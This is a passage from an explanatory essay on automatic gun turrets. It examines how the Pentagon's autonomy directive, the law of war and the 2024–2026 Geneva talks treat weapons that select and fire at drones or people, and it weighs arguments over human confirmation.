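An operator may also use one decision to select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a general class of targets doesn't count as a group. If ten drones approach a vehicle together and the operator approves the ten on her screen, she has selected them, and the gun remains semi-autonomous. If an officer instead allows fire at any drone in the northern sector for ten minutes, he has approved a class, and the gun is autonomous.

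The same definition presumably applies to people. An operator could approve eight soldiers in a line of trees as one group, and the gun could fire at them one after another. The directive doesn't require anyone to look again before the gun fires at the eighth, who may have dropped his rifle by then. So even a semi-autonomous gun doesn't need separate approval for every shot.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

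In every category, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive's glossary doesn't define the phrase. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, the US government explained that "appropriate" is flexible because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation.

The rule names commanders as well as operators, so the judgement can come before the engagement. A ship's captain exercises it when he sets Phalanx to automatic. At the checkpoint described earlier, the officer who switches on the gun at dusk and leaves also exercises some judgement. The directive doesn't settle whether that would be enough for a gun aimed at people, so senior officials would have to decide when they reviewed the weapon.

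Other provisions are more definite. The weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get further input from an operator. Its controls must clearly show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform itself. That would rule out a screen where "approve" could mean either one burst or permission to keep firing.

### Testing

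The service that buys a weapon must test it under realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts and uses countermeasures, as the Marines did when they fooled a detector with a cardboard box. If the software changes later, testers must check that the safety features still work. The service must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that require new tests, such as when a unit takes a gun with a desert-trained detector to a snowy country.

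Under the directive, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission, so these duties allow for a weapon that sometimes hits the wrong target. The directive doesn't give a number for what is acceptable, or separate levels for drones and people.

The tests also need people to run them and follow up on the results. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes how GAO, the congressional auditor, surveyed officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of the ten identify targets automatically. Three officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. The office that helps staff learn those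 principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. GAO asked about a 2021 memo, not the directive, and some projects were at an early stage, so the answers don't prove that anyone broke the directive. But the directive also requires monitoring, and officials who don't know whether it will happen are probably not preparing for it.

### Senior review and the waiver

Most autonomous weapons also need the unanimous approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first review and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

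At the first review, senior officials check that the design allows for human judgement and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check the test plans and a preliminary legal review. At the second, they look for test evidence, adequate training and a completed legal review. "Fielding" includes the operational use of a prototype, but not tests, exercises or experiments. A company can therefore demonstrate an automatic turret on a range before any senior official has approved it.

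The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) excluded the legal review from this waiver. The 2023 edition dropped that exclusion, although another paragraph still requires the services to carry out legal reviews of these weapons. Congress has since legislated on the notification of waivers, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

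### How the exemptions treat people

Some weapons can skip the senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they are not meant to act autonomously in any mode. Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt if they defend occupied bases, crewed vehicles or crewed ships against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Phalanx is the obvious model for this exemption. The 2023 edition also exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and boats, and non-lethal methods, such as jamming, when the target is equipment. All of these still need ordinary approval, testing and legal review.

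The 2012 edition let supervised weapons select targets for local defence without senior review, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". The 2023 edition limits this exemption to "materiel targets". Neither exemption covers a gun that selects a person on foot by itself. Neither edition bans such a gun, but both send it to senior reviewers, who may approve it.

The 2023 wording does not protect people inside a target. The Pentagon uses "materiel" for military equipment, including tanks and aircraft, so the exemption can cover a gun that fires automatically at a helicopter with four people aboard. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a gun that fires at a car speeding towards a base. A civilian car isn't military equipment, but an officer could argue that the gun was meant to stop car bombs, which are weapons. If the department accepted that argument, it could apply the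 Phalanx test of speed and course to cars without the three officials ever considering that a speeding car might have a sick child in the back seat. The next edition should explicitly exclude occupied civilian vehicles from the exemption.

The exemptions have also grown. In 2012 they covered weapons defending crewed installations on site or the ship or vehicle that carried them. They now also cover networked weapons located elsewhere. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles doesn't require the attack to be fast or massed. A Bullfrog on a robot buggy could therefore fire automatically at one slow drone without senior review, as long as an operator could stop it. This is hard to justify by the need to save lives in seconds, since nobody is aboard the buggy.

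The 2012 edition also required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle be designed so that it could not choose new targets after losing contact with its operator. The 2023 edition doesn't repeat this rule. The omission may make little practical difference, because a weapon meant to choose targets after losing contact would count as autonomous and, having no supervisor, would need senior review. But the old rule was a plain instruction to engineers about lost links, which are common at the front in Ukraine.

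### One turret with four settings

The table shows how the directive would treat a new Army turret on a crewed truck if the turret had only one of these settings.

| Setting | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted aiming: the operator picks a target and the software aims | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Human confirmation: the software proposes a drone or a person and the operator approves | Semi-autonomous | No |
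| Human veto against drones attacking the truck | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, if the attack is time-critical or a saturation attack |
| Human veto against people | Autonomous, whether or not the supervisor can stop it in time | Yes, before development and before fielding |

If the gun targets people, it is doubtful that a veto would make it "operator-supervised". The first burst may kill a farmer, so a supervisor with two seconds to react can hardly intervene before "unacceptable" damage occurs. The gun needs senior review whether or not it counts as operator-supervised.

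A turret with all four settings also needs the review, because the directive applies it to weapons that have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. The manufacturer can't avoid this by delivering the turret with human confirmation switched on. The semi-autonomous exemption may leave a gap, though, because it depends on how the department intends the weapon to function. If the Army declared that it would never use the automatic firing mode, it might treat the turret as semi-autonomous, even though changing one software setting would turn that mode on. The department has to document why a weapon is exempt, and reviewers should use that record to ask what the software can do as well as what the Army plans to do with it.

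If the Army buys a turret to shoot at drones and later adds people to its targets, the change needs a senior review. Commanders also need approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions. A captain who switched the turret to automatic fire at people without approval would break the policy, though the policy alone wouldn't stop the gun from firing.

A setting that doesn't require senior review isn't necessarily safe. A turret that proposes people as targets is exempt from the review as long as an operator approves each target, even if she has only a second to look at it. Ordinary testing is supposed to catch that problem, since the controls must let operators make "informed and appropriate decisions". But the three senior officials don't have to see the test results.

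### For and against a flexible standard

A rule that a human must confirm every shot would have made Phalanx nearly useless against a missile six seconds from the ship. The rule would have needed exceptions for missiles, then for mortar shells and probably for drones. A flexible standard can cover all of these without a new rule for each weapon.

The directive can also require more than an approval. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). An operator who presses the button ten times in 17 seconds would satisfy a simple rule of human confirmation, but reviewers could still send the turret back if they found that she had no chance to exercise an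 appropriate level of judgement.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the directive's 2023 revision, told NOTUS that its drafters meant it to adapt to new technology. He was not very worried about another update, because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. Reliability is a weaker safeguard than he suggests, since a gun that hits every armed person it detects is reliable in one sense but would also kill an armed farmer. Horowitz also thought it would be useful for Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law.

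Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the new edition grew from 15 pages to 24, with a flow chart for deciding which weapons need review and a working group to support the reviewers. Experts told the site that the changes made a vague process usable without adding major new limits. The Pentagon also wrote that the directive's core was unchanged (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 edition, published an annotated version of the new one.

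Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for binding international rules, criticized the directive's lack of radical change and called it an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks. It also objected to the secrecy of the reviews. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through senior review. Human Rights Watch reports that a Pentagon official, asked in January 2023 whether any had done so since, declined to comment on individual weapons.

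The secrecy seriously weakens the case for flexibility. Courts also use flexible standards, such as "reasonable care", but they publish their decisions, so people can learn what the words mean in practice. Nobody outside the Pentagon can do that with "appropriate levels of human judgment". The department could publish at least the type of target, the degree of human control and the outcome of each review without revealing how to defeat the weapon.

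Human Rights Watch also wanted to know who decides whether a weapon needs a review. The 2023 edition gives only part of the answer. The working group can advise on whether a review is needed, but only when a service or agency asks, and a service that wrongly considers its turret exempt might never do so.

### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires a yearly review of it. The update must fit a policy of faster AI adoption, including the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The memorandum also requires rigorous testing and keeps commanders accountable for the use of AI.

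The directive requires systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". It does not mention a human approving each shot. A gun that fires unless a human vetoes the shot could meet the definition of controllable, and so could one that a supervisor switches off after it has shot somebody, because the corrective action can come after the outcome.

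A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that weaker safeguards would put American soldiers, allies and civilians at risk of being shot. He also warned that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing people in a country that hosts American bases, so that that country's government would restrict or end American access. Gallego asked Hegseth to answer six questions by 26 June, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. He had not received a reply when he spoke to NOTUS, but the deadline had probably not yet passed.

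The Senate's defence bill, which had not reached the floor in mid-June, would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", NOTUS reported. This would put the directive's phrase into law but leave it just as vague. The bill would also write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to tell Congress about incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of safety tests. The reporting requirement may be more useful than the phrase, because a count of incidents, together with the hours that crews leave guns on automatic, would begin to provide an accident rate, which is missing even for Phalanx after more than forty years.

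The 90 days ended on 3 September, but no revised directive appears to have been public by early December 2026. Military Times was still citing the January 2023 edition two weeks after the deadline. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have circulated a new text internally. Trump's memorandum also announced a classified annex on sensitive issues, so some of the new policy may stay secret.

There are competing proposals for the revision. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. This would change little for a turret with its own computer, since the software is already part of the weapon. It would matter if one program in a command post chose targets for a dozen guns that each looked like an ordinary remote weapon station.

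Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development. In November he said, "We have to have appropriate human judgment at every level" (Hindustan Times, *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon's Emil Michael Says*). That suggests the revised directive will keep the phrase "appropriate human judgment", but it doesn't show what he would accept as appropriate for a gun aimed at people.

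### Pressure to move faster

The Pentagon's doctrine on choosing targets gives a better idea of the department's direction. The department approved a new edition in April 2026, which is unclassified but not public. Bloomberg reviewed it, and NDTV carries the report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which "a human initiates actions" to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". For a gun, that would mean replacing human confirmation with a human veto. The chapter says the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems", but warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight.

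The doctrine describes a possible future and doesn't exempt any gun from the directive. A Pentagon official, asked about the doctrine, told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Phalanx does both in automatic mode, so the statement can be true only if the official didn't count Phalanx's software as AI. Such a narrow definition of AI would make the assurance much less comforting.

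A memo from Hegseth has more immediate effects on guns aimed at drones. Under the first version, signed on 28 September, lawyers should finish reviewing an anti-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a significant change creates a new risk. Officials who reject a request must sign an explanation. Under a corrected version of 5 November, they must also record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's anti-drone task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

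Delay can kill people, since soldiers without a working gun are exposed to every drone that reaches them. Commanders are supposed to weigh the risk of using a weapon against the risk of waiting. But an official who rejects a turret has to explain the decision to superiors, which makes it tempting to approve a doubtful one. The department says the September memo doesn't change the rules on operational use, and neither published account mentions a change to the senior review. The greatest risk is with a turret that can also aim at people. Lawyers might need much longer than ten days to consider that use.

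On 30 September Hegseth also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and provide drones and robots for all the armed forces, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Its planners aim for an initial capability by 1 October 2027, Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Such a command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the planners' memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

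The planners want the command to have some of the powers of a military service, including over buying weapons. Under the directive, the services submit weapons for senior review, while combatant commanders make sure that their forces don't use them outside the exemptions. The new command might do both, as Special Operations Command already does. The three reviewers would still be outside the command, but they can only review the weapons submitted to them. The command, which has a year to show results, would decide for itself whether its turrets were exempt.

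## The law of war and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The law of war would still apply to a turret if the Pentagon rewrote its directive. That law consists of treaties and custom, which is practice that states accept as binding even without a treaty. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The most detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Governments have argued in Geneva for more than a decade about whether weapons that choose their own targets need further rules, and in November 2026 they extended the talks by two years.

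### The rules that apply to a shot

Article 48 of the protocol contains the duty of distinction. Under Article 51, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Soldiers may therefore shoot a civilian who is attacking them, but not one who merely carries a rifle. Article 50 requires soldiers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about his status. Britain declared when it joined that this rule applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment, and that it doesn't override a commander's duty to protect his troops.

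Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Governments generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. A crew under fire, for example, can check less than one behind armour on a quiet road. Soldiers must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or protected.

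The rule of proportionality, in Articles 51 and 57, forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

Article 41 protects people who are out of the fight. Soldiers may not attack someone who has clearly shown that he wants to surrender or who is too badly wounded to defend himself, as long as he does nothing hostile and doesn't try to escape. The protection covers anyone they recognise, or should recognise in the circumstances, as out of the fight, so an army can't excuse an attack simply because its soldiers didn't look. The First Geneva Convention, which every state has joined, also protects wounded soldiers.

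Article 36 requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. A turret might pass this review for use against drones but not against people. Mexico told the Geneva experts that such reviews are needed to establish in advance the conditions for lawful use, according to a United Nations transcript. States don't have to publish the results.

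### Countries outside the protocol

More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, including Russia, Ukraine, Britain and both Koreas. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. Iran, Turkey, India, Pakistan, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Myanmar, Sri Lanka, Azerbaijan and several smaller states have not joined either.

Customary international law still binds these countries, and they broadly accept distinction, proportionality and the protection of people who surrender, but they disagree more about the details. American military lawyers long denied that customary law included a presumption of civilian status. In 2023 the Pentagon changed its law-of-war manual to instruct commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey insisted in September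 2026 that the duties in the Geneva experts' report, including legal reviews, apply to each state only to the extent of its own obligations.

### A turret that fires at armed people

Suppose an army sets a turret at the checkpoint described earlier to fire automatically at anyone its software labels "person with rifle". The farmer is a civilian even though he carries a rifle. In the earlier example of ten armed people on a road, nine were farmers or local police and one was an attacker. An officer who knew this and still switched the turret on would be acting unlawfully, even if the software never mistook a spade for a rifle, because the law protects most of the people the turret would shoot.

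The case is harder if the civilians have fled and nine of the ten are enemy soldiers. Article 50 sets no threshold for how much doubt is too much. The radio and the empty houses give the officer good reason to expect soldiers, but he still has to do everything feasible to verify that the armed man is one. If there is a soldier with a loudspeaker beside the turret and the man is still 400 metres away, a shouted challenge is feasible.

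An enemy soldier who comes to surrender with his weapon slung across his back may not yet have "clearly" expressed his intention. The law doesn't oblige an army to invite him to surrender before shooting, but if the turret can't recognise any signal of surrender, he has no way to save himself. An army that used such a turret would arguably come close to breaking Article 40, which forbids fighting on the basis that there shall be no survivors.

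These rules mainly protect civilians and enemy soldiers, so they give almost no protection to a soldier returning from a friendly patrol. A turret could comply with the principle of distinction and still endanger its own side's troops.

Suppose the turret correctly identifies an enemy soldier, but a family is walking behind him. Killing one soldier usually brings a small military advantage, so the likely death of a child would make the shot disproportionate. Engineers could program the turret not to fire when anyone else is in the picture, but the turret would still miss people behind a hedge, whom an officer might know about because a school has just let out.

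### Whether a person must verify each target

Most of these rules require a result without specifying who must achieve it. For example, civilians must not be the target, and an attack must stop when a mistake becomes apparent. But Article 57 requires the people who plan or decide upon an attack to verify the target. Lawyers disagree about what that means for an automatic gun, partly because the protocol defines an attack only as an act of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence.

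On the strict reading, each burst at a new person is a new attack, so a human must decide on it and verify the target. Article 51 supports this reading because it forbids attacks not directed at a specific military objective, and the officer who switches on a turret at dusk has no specific objective in mind. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the officer may not know what the weapon will hit, or when or where.

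On the looser reading, the attack includes everything the gun does within the time and area the officer has set. He verifies the attack beforehand from intelligence, warnings to civilians and test results, and decides on it when he switches the gun on. The protocol doesn't require anyone to look at each target in person, just as an artillery officer who shells a wood full of enemy soldiers hasn't seen each of them. Turkey took a similar view in September when it said human control doesn't have to be constant and direct in every phase of a weapon's use.

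The looser reading fits what armed forces already do. The strict one, applied consistently, would seem to forbid Phalanx from firing automatically at a missile, which few governments would accept. Even under the looser reading, an officer whose attack lasts all night and covers a whole road has to be able to answer for everyone who may walk down that road before morning. He can't do that at a checkpoint, so both readings rule out the turret there.

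The readings would lead to different results on a battlefield without civilians, where an officer might let a gun fire for ten minutes at the only people he has reason to expect. The looser reading could allow this, but it is hard to reconcile with the duty to stop when a mistake becomes apparent, because an officer who isn't watching won't notice the mistake. He would at least need somebody at the screen who could recognise a surrender and stop the gun in time.

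A draft considered at the Geneva talks in September would have required humans to review military targets identified by AI before an attack. The United States and Russia had this requirement removed, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which relays a Washington Post report based on documents and three people familiar with the closed talks. The deletion makes it harder to claim that states agree existing law requires such a review. It doesn't show that the law lacks this requirement, since a government may refuse to restate a rule for many reasons.

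### "Meaningful human control"

Campaigners want the law to require "meaningful human control". The British group Article 36, named after the rule on weapon reviews, popularised the phrase in 2013. The phrase has no agreed definition, but it usually means that a person understands how the weapon will behave, knows enough about the target and its surroundings to judge the attack, and can intervene in time. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control.

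"Meaningful human control" is as vague as "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the Pentagon's directive, but it suggests that a person must stay involved after the weapon is activated. A commander can exercise judgment when he switches on a turret, but it would be odd to say that he still controls it while he is asleep.

For a time the negotiators used a compromise, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In January 2026 one delegation wanted to ban any system that doesn't allow for this or for meaningful human control, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. The negotiators finally settled on "control and human judgment". Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript. Italy's delegate said they can do so "directly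 or indirectly". If setting a time limit and a sector counts as indirect control, a commander who sets both and then goes to bed may meet the requirement.

### What the Red Cross would forbid

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of war and has a formal role under the Geneva Conventions, made a more precise proposal in 2021. States would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects their users can't sufficiently understand and predict. For all other autonomous weapons, states would limit the targets, area, duration and number of engagements, and require supervision by someone who can intervene. The ICRC also suggested keeping these weapons away from civilians.

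The ICRC's *working paper on critical elements for inclusion in a legally binding instrument* (2026) repeats the ban on targeting people directly and would restrict the remaining weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks. Whether a car or a bridge is a military objective depends on how someone uses it, and the ICRC doesn't want to leave that kind of judgement to software.

The table applies the proposal to guns from earlier sections.

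| Gun and use | Under the Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|
| CROWS, with an operator who selects and fires | Not affected |
| Bullfrog, with an operator who approves each target | Not affected |
| Phalanx firing automatically at missiles | Permitted within limits and under supervision |
| Phalanx firing automatically at a crewed warplane | Apparently permitted on the same terms |
| Bullfrog or Sky Sentinel firing automatically at attack drones | Permitted on the same terms |
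| A turret firing automatically at speeding civilian cars | Forbidden, because a car is not military by nature |
| A Korean sentry gun firing automatically at people | Forbidden, even in the demilitarised zone |
| Any gun that fires at people unless a supervisor stops it | Forbidden |

The Red Cross suggested keeping autonomous weapons away from civilians as one possible limit. This would be difficult for Sky Sentinel, which is meant to protect a city. Because the limit is only a suggestion, a treaty could exempt guns that shoot only at uncrewed targets and use ammunition that is safe to fire over houses.

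It is less clear which guns are too unpredictable. A turret whose detector works well in summer and badly in snow is predictable if its crew know this and switch it off when snow falls. The same turret would be dangerous with a crew who had seen only the summer results. The ban on unpredictable weapons would therefore have to cover testing and training as well as the gun.

A ban by type of target is easier to verify than a requirement for "meaningful human control". An inspector with access to the software could check whether a turret can select people, but measuring whether an operator's attention was meaningful would be much harder. The ban also removes the need to settle what counts as a single attack, at least for people on foot.

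The main objection to the proposal is that it forbids automatic fire even where everyone in range is an enemy. An army facing thousands of attackers would lose the temporary permission to fire automatically that seemed most defensible on the Korean border, though it could still let an operator approve fire on a particular group of attackers at once. The proposal also does little to protect soldiers inside vehicles. A gun allowed to fire automatically at tanks could hit a crew climbing out to surrender, so its supervisor would have to watch for that.

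### What the experts agreed in September

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Any of its 128 member states can block a decision. A group of government experts met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to draft "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reports that the group reached consensus on the night of 4 September.

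The experts agreed on a working description of a lethal autonomous weapon. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), their draft from the previous December, describes it as a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. "Identify" must mean "classify" here, because otherwise no existing gun would fit the description.

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said for the record that he understood the final wording to depend on what a system can do, not what it was designed to do. On his reading, a turret with an automatic setting is an autonomous weapon even if its owner has promised never to use that setting. This closes the gap that the Pentagon's exemption for semi-autonomous weapons may leave open.

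The chair, In den Bosch, also distinguished between a specific group of targets chosen by the people behind an attack and a class of targets from which the system chooses. The Pentagon's directive makes nearly the same distinction. Colombia wants future work to build on the chair's statement, but Turkey regards the description itself as merely descriptive.

Several governments were disappointed by what the experts left out, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting a week later. Brazil regretted the absence of requirements that autonomous weapons be reliable and predictable and that people be able to trace how they were used. Norway regretted the loss of a rule that a human must authorise important changes to a weapon's targets, and Ireland regretted the loss of legal reviews after a weapon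 is modified. For guns, the last two omissions may matter most, because a software update can make a turret that an army bought to shoot down drones target people too.

The United States told the same meeting that the group had needed more time to agree on how to review modifications, but Austria criticized a few delegations for proposing fundamental changes at the last minute. Both accounts may be true, since fifteen hours of revision on the final day was little time for a subject that had already taken three years.

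### Two more years

The Seventh Review Conference, where member states were to decide what to do with the experts' work, opened on 16 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end, and that no other state backed it. The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, describes an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

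The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have, Anews reports. It may recommend a binding protocol but doesn't have to. The decision changes nothing for an army choosing a turret today. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes a Swiss foreign ministry release that called the decision a mandate to begin drafting. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

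In September the United States argued for a mandate lasting several years, with more meetings on how existing law applies and voluntary exchanges about what each state does. By November it was proposing non-binding guidelines that would take five years to draft. More detail on existing law would be useful, above all on who must verify a target, but many armies would have bought their guns before the guidelines were finished in 2031.

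Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions. In its view, existing law applies fully to these weapons and requires human control, but each state should choose the form of that control. That choice makes the requirement much weaker, because a state could choose a form that leaves nobody watching. Russia also claimed that autonomous weapons can reduce harm. This is plausible for a gun that shoots down a drone before it hits a block of flats, but it doesn't follow for a gun aimed at people.

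Israel said less, but it praised the experts' report, stressed that the text leaves open what kind of instrument should follow, and offered to continue the discussion. By November it was opposing binding rules together with the United States and Russia, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed immediate negotiations on binding rules. Around 100 states supported such rules in November. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. The increase may be partly due to the different wording of the two questions. In October, 163 states in a United Nations committee approved a resolution that, according to the Red Cross, called for negotiations on an instrument.

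Reports conflict on where France and Germany stand on a binding law. RBC-Ukraine, citing the Guardian, lists Britain, France and Germany among the opponents. IBTimes UK, citing the American broadcaster NPR, reports that France and Germany are calling for a strict timetable to negotiate one. France's statement in September may explain the confusion, since France was open to negotiations but also ready to accept a weaker mandate that everyone could support.

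Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict all others. Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said the delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk". According to RBC-Ukraine, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch pointed out that states have negotiated treaties in 15 months. This is easier outside a forum where one government can block the rest. States negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines outside such a forum, after talks under the 1980 convention had failed to produce a ban.

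Singapore's delegate gave the best argument against hurrying, saying that a binding treaty would be the gold standard, but not if the states most capable of building these weapons stay out. The ban on anti-personnel mines gives some support to both sides. Most countries joined it and the trade in those mines shrank, but the United States and Russia never joined. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left because they fear a Russian attack.

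A treaty on autonomous guns could affect what manufacturers sell even if the main manufacturing countries did not join it. DoDAAM says it added human confirmation to the Super aEgis II because its customers asked for safeguards. If the law required enough customers to ask for them, a manufacturer might find it simpler to build every gun without the ability to fire at people automatically.

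## Whether human confirmation prevents mistaken shootings

The Red Cross proposal would have a human make every decision to shoot at people on foot, which assumes that humans make fewer or less serious mistakes than machines. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, disputes this, arguing that soldiers break the law of war so often that machines could eventually do better.

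### Arkin's case for machines without fear

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin expects that machines could obey the law better than soldiers do, though not perfectly, and gives six reasons. A machine doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target is uncertain. It has no fear or anger. It can avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress make new information fit what they already expect. Future sensors may detect more than a soldier can see, and a machine can combine information from many sources faster than a soldier can. Finally, a machine working beside soldiers could report their crimes, which might lead them to commit fewer.

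His main evidence about soldiers is a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the Army Surgeon General's office. About 10% said they had mistreated non-combatants, which meant needlessly damaging property or hitting or kicking someone. About 17% agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Angry soldiers were about twice as likely to behave unethically. 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

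These alarming figures mostly concern cruelty and contempt. They don't measure how often soldiers shoot someone by mistake, and even a calm, decent gunner can take a farmer for an attacker.

Remote control already provides part of what Arkin wants. The Ukrainian operator 10 kilometres from his robot has no need to shoot first to save himself, although he may still be angry or afraid for his comrades. Removing him would take his anger out of the decision, but the officer who chooses the gun's targets could still be angry. If that officer sets the gun to treat everyone on a road as hostile, it will do so, whereas a soldier given the same order might refuse.

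Arkin's idea can also work with an operator still in control. An army could build a gun that fires only if the operator approves and the software detects no reason to hold fire, such as raised hands or a child in the picture. The no-fire zones on CROWS are a crude version of this. Such software could prevent some shots fired in anger or fear, and its errors would mostly cause the gun to hold fire.

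Arkin is more guarded in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*. He expects machines to outperform soldiers in narrow, well-defined situations, mainly in wars between states, "but not soon and not easily". He supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards, but adds that if machines did prove better, there might be a moral duty to use them. That is hard to dispute, because insisting on human confirmation would then lead to more innocent deaths. However, nobody seems to have published a comparison showing that any gun aimed at people outperforms soldiers.

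### Intentions and missing context

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) objects that identifying a fighter without a uniform often requires judging his intentions. In its example, a frightened mother runs after her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier understands the scene and holds his fire, while a machine might detect only a person running towards it and two armed people.

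Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, says that machines lack adequate sensors, a definition of a civilian that programmers can write as code, and common sense about the battlefield. Additional Protocol I is little help with the definition, because it describes civilians only as people who are not combatants. His example is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that dives onto enemy radars. It can recognise a radar signal but cannot determine whether the radar stands on an anti-aircraft site or on the roof of a school. Sharkey adds that Arkin's software would depend on information from other systems that nobody had yet built. Arkin himself counts telling combatants from non-combatants among the "daunting problems" that remain.

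Parts of this objection are out of date. Neural networks learn from examples and don't need a written definition, and a current model might well recognise children with toy guns in a clear video. Human Rights Watch also goes too far when it suggests that a system needs emotions to judge what people intend. Software could learn that an adult running after children is probably frightened without feeling fear itself.

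The harder problem is that the video may not show the decisive fact, as at the checkpoint described earlier. Engineers could connect the software to a patrol schedule, but that would help only if somebody had entered the latest change of route. They could hardly give it everything a sergeant had noticed in a month on the same road.

An operator who has only the software's information lacks the same facts, so her confirmation may add little. She is useful if she has other information, or the time and means to get it.

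### The same software at a fence and over a base

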